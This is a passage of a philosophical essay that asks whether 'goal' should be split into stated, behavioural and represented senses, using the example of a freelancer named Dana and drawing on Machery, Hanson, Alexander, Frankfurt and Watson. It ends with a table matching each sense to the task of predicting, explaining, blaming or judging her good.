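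Dana's evenings could involve all of these. She may want her clients to have answers and look for a way to send them. Nine o'clock may also prompt her to open the laptop and expect relief. In that case she would be frustrated if the relief didn't come, but wouldn't look for other ways to get it. Her quick replies may also lead clients to recommend her, which brings more work and more evening messages, without her ever thinking of it.

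This division explains more than the others because each mechanism would respond differently if her circumstances changed. It also helps avoid a mistake that Castelfranchi says psychologists often make, which is to attribute all behaviour that looks purposeful to a conscious or unconscious intention. The label "non-conscious intention" makes that mistake easy, since it is the only one of the three that refers to a hidden cause. Castelfranchi wonders whether conditioned responses explain in general why people act against their better judgment, but he offers no data. He also leaves open whether people can pursue true goals unconsciously.

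In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed that scientists should give up a word if it covers kinds of thing so different that findings about one don't carry over to the others, and if using it holds research back. He applied this test to "concept", which psychologists use for a summary of what dogs are typically like, for memories of particular dogs, and for beliefs about what makes something a dog. In his view, these have too little in common for one theory to cover them.

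"Goal" in the everyday sense does badly on Machery's criterion. Psychologists have found that people's stated intentions predict behaviour better when the intentions are stable, but this finding doesn't apply to a rat pressing a lever, because the rat hasn't stated anything. Represented goals do better. For example, the devaluation test applies to both rats and people. So the criterion supports dropping the undivided word "goal" from research and keeping "represented goal", which isn't one of the three labels.

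The criterion has less force outside research. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and most people who buy jade bracelets don't need two words.

### Predicting, explaining and blaming

Dana's partner can predict an ordinary evening from what Dana did on recent ones. If something important changes, her partner also needs to know whether Dana goes to the laptop because of a represented goal or out of habit.

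An explanation requires the same knowledge, and people often get explanations wrong by assuming the worst. The economist Robin Hanson holds in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* that low motives often explain behaviour better than the high ones people profess. For example, people say they chose a profession to help others when they wanted income or prestige. If Dana keeps breaking her word about the evenings, someone who thinks like this may conclude that she never cared about them.

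Salamon has a good reply. She says people research hospitals as badly for their own treatment as for their parents'. If that showed they don't care about their parents, it would also show they don't care about staying alive, yet they would run from a tiger. She thinks the better explanation is that people are bad at connecting what they do with what they want. Dana's partner could test this by checking whether Dana also neglects things that nobody doubts she wants done, such as sending out her own invoices.

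Holding someone responsible requires yet another kind of evidence. Dana's partner can hold her to a promise whether or not she meant it. Blame usually depends more on what she meant to do. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law from 1962, someone brings about a result purposely only if doing so is her "conscious object", so a non-conscious intention wouldn't qualify. But a person can also be at fault under the code through recklessness or negligence, without intending any harm. If Dana sends a confidential file to the wrong client because she answers messages half asleep, the client has good reason to complain whether or not she had a hidden goal.

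### What would be good for Dana?

Alexander describes a wealthy woman who belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation. But she can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car, and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish. Anyone who wants to respect her wishes has to decide whether to follow her opinions or her behaviour.

Alexander would go by her opinions. He thinks conscious minds can be rational, have morals and have experiences, while unconscious minds lack all of these, so the wishes of unconscious minds don't count. Hanson, who had argued against this kind of partiality, replied that he had never claimed the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He wanted the conflicting parts of a person to find a compromise, but said that several people he had recently suggested this to all preferred "vigilant internal war".

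Hanson makes the same case about conflict in general. Caplan quotes him on Econlib (2009) as saying that every side can expect to gain more from compromise than from all-out conflict. Suppose Dana has 15 hours to herself over five weekday evenings. Without a deal, she loses an hour each evening torn between the laptop and the sofa, and gives six of the remaining ten hours to clients and four to rest. A timetable with eight hours for clients and seven for rest would give her more of both.

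Caplan objects that some people do better by fighting, and that one willing fighter is enough to start a conflict. A reader of his post answers that a side's strength affects the terms of a good deal but not whether one exists, as long as fighting uses something up and neither side overrates its chances. If the pull to the laptop is usually stronger, the timetable has to allow more hours for clients. The reader accepts that the argument fails if the sides are fighting over something they can't divide, and assumes that they can enforce any deal they make.

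Alexander thinks this last condition can't hold within one person. He later compared bargaining with the unconscious to offering tornadoes some fake villages to destroy if they leave the real towns alone. Both sides would benefit, but no tornado would keep to the deal. He doesn't recommend suppressing every urge. He compares giving in to some of them to foresters allowing small fires to prevent large ones, which they do because they understand how fires spread, not out of fairness to the fire.

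Who is right depends on why Dana goes to the laptop. If she still has the goal of being reliable, promising clients an answer by the next morning would be a compromise in Hanson's sense, and we don't have to imagine a second person inside her who agrees to it. If only a habit is left, a timetable that has her sitting on the sofa with the laptop twice a week would probably maintain the habit.

Alexander also denies that an unconscious urge deserves any respect. As an example, he describes an urge from his obsessive-compulsive disorder to close a door 82 times, which leaves him uncomfortable for the rest of the day if he resists it. A critic in the comments replied that his evidence that his conscious mind is superior was that mind's own opinion, which could easily be self-serving. Alexander answered that one could dismiss any argument this way, since he also relies on his own opinion when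 he judges that a creationist is wrong about evolution.

That is true, but he and the creationist can both look at fossils. In Dana's case, the closest equivalent evidence is her later regret, which Bratman's test also relies on. That regret could give her partner a reason to side with her stated wish without assuming that conscious wishes are better.

Alexander is also wrong to use consciousness to separate the two kinds of intention. He is conscious of the urge to close the door, and Dana may be conscious of her pull towards the laptop. In a later discussion, he accepted that it was better to separate desires a person regards as her own from those that feel alien to her.

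### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt drew a similar distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him a "wanton". He also distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to be moved by it. His example is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug.

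If we use Frankfurt's distinction to pick out the goal Dana endorses, that goal is keeping her evenings free if she would rather not be moved by the pull to the laptop. But it is replying promptly to clients if she thinks it over and decides that she is proud of never keeping them waiting.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. Unless something gives the second desire special authority, Dana can ask whether she endorses her endorsement, and so on without end. What someone endorses may also be worse than what moves her. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and despises himself for being too weak to do it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that Huck deserves praise for not handing Jim over. So what a person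 endorses is good evidence of what would be good for her, but she can be wrong about that.

A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argues that people aren't irrational when their stated preferences depart from those their behaviour reveals, because a rational agent can be indifferent to anything, including its own inclinations. If Dana seems to be trying to please her clients whenever she isn't thinking about it, that gives her no reason to continue once she decides she doesn't want to.

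This is right about what Dana is free to want, but it overstates how much a statement counts. One reply in the same discussion imagines a robot that shoots at blue things. When someone asks who should decide what it wants, it gives a long, modest answer about a wiser version of itself, then goes straight back to shooting. Nobody should make big changes to the world because of that answer. Dana's statement deserves more weight if it affects something, for example if she puts the laptop in a cupboard or thanks her partner for hiding it, even if this happens long before she succeeds.

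Another reply was that people's philosophical opinions vary far more than their basic desires, so going by stated preferences would make human values look extremely diverse. They may really be that diverse. The same commenter added that their own philosophical values gave a lot of weight to basic desires. Dana's could too, and on reflection she may decide that such a strong, long-standing desire deserves two evenings a week.

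### Which sense serves which use

| What someone wants to do | What to look at | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict an ordinary evening | The outcome Dana's behaviour tends to bring about | Her circumstances change |
| Explain why she worked | A represented goal, if one guided her | Only a habit was at work |
| Hold her to her word | Her stated intention | Her partner had already released her |
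| Blame her for a result | What she intended, or how careless she was | Nobody could have expected her to foresee the result |
| Do what is good for her | What she endorses on reflection | She doesn't know what it costs her |

No row needs a separate category for non-conscious intention. A non-conscious intention explains her evening because it is a represented goal, and a conscious one would explain it in the same way. Whether she is conscious of the goal matters for deciding whether to ask her about it or find out by other means.

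The best argument for splitting the word is that these uses call for different evidence, and people who have only one word tend to treat evidence for one use as evidence for another. Suppose Dana's partner watches her work every evening for a month, concludes that her goal is to please her clients, and stops helping her keep her evenings free. Those 30 evenings were good evidence of what she would do on the next one, but little evidence of what would be good for her. With separate words, her partner would have had to notice and defend the step from the first conclusion to the second.

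The best argument for keeping one word is that a person's stated, behavioural and hidden goals are all the same kind of thing. A doctor can distinguish between a fever the patient complains about, one that shows on the thermometer and one that nobody has noticed, but she needs the word "fever" for all three to ask why the patient's complaint doesn't match the thermometer reading. Someone who had only the three labels could fill in all of them for Dana and think the job was done, without asking whether her old resolution still has anything to do with why she opens the laptop.
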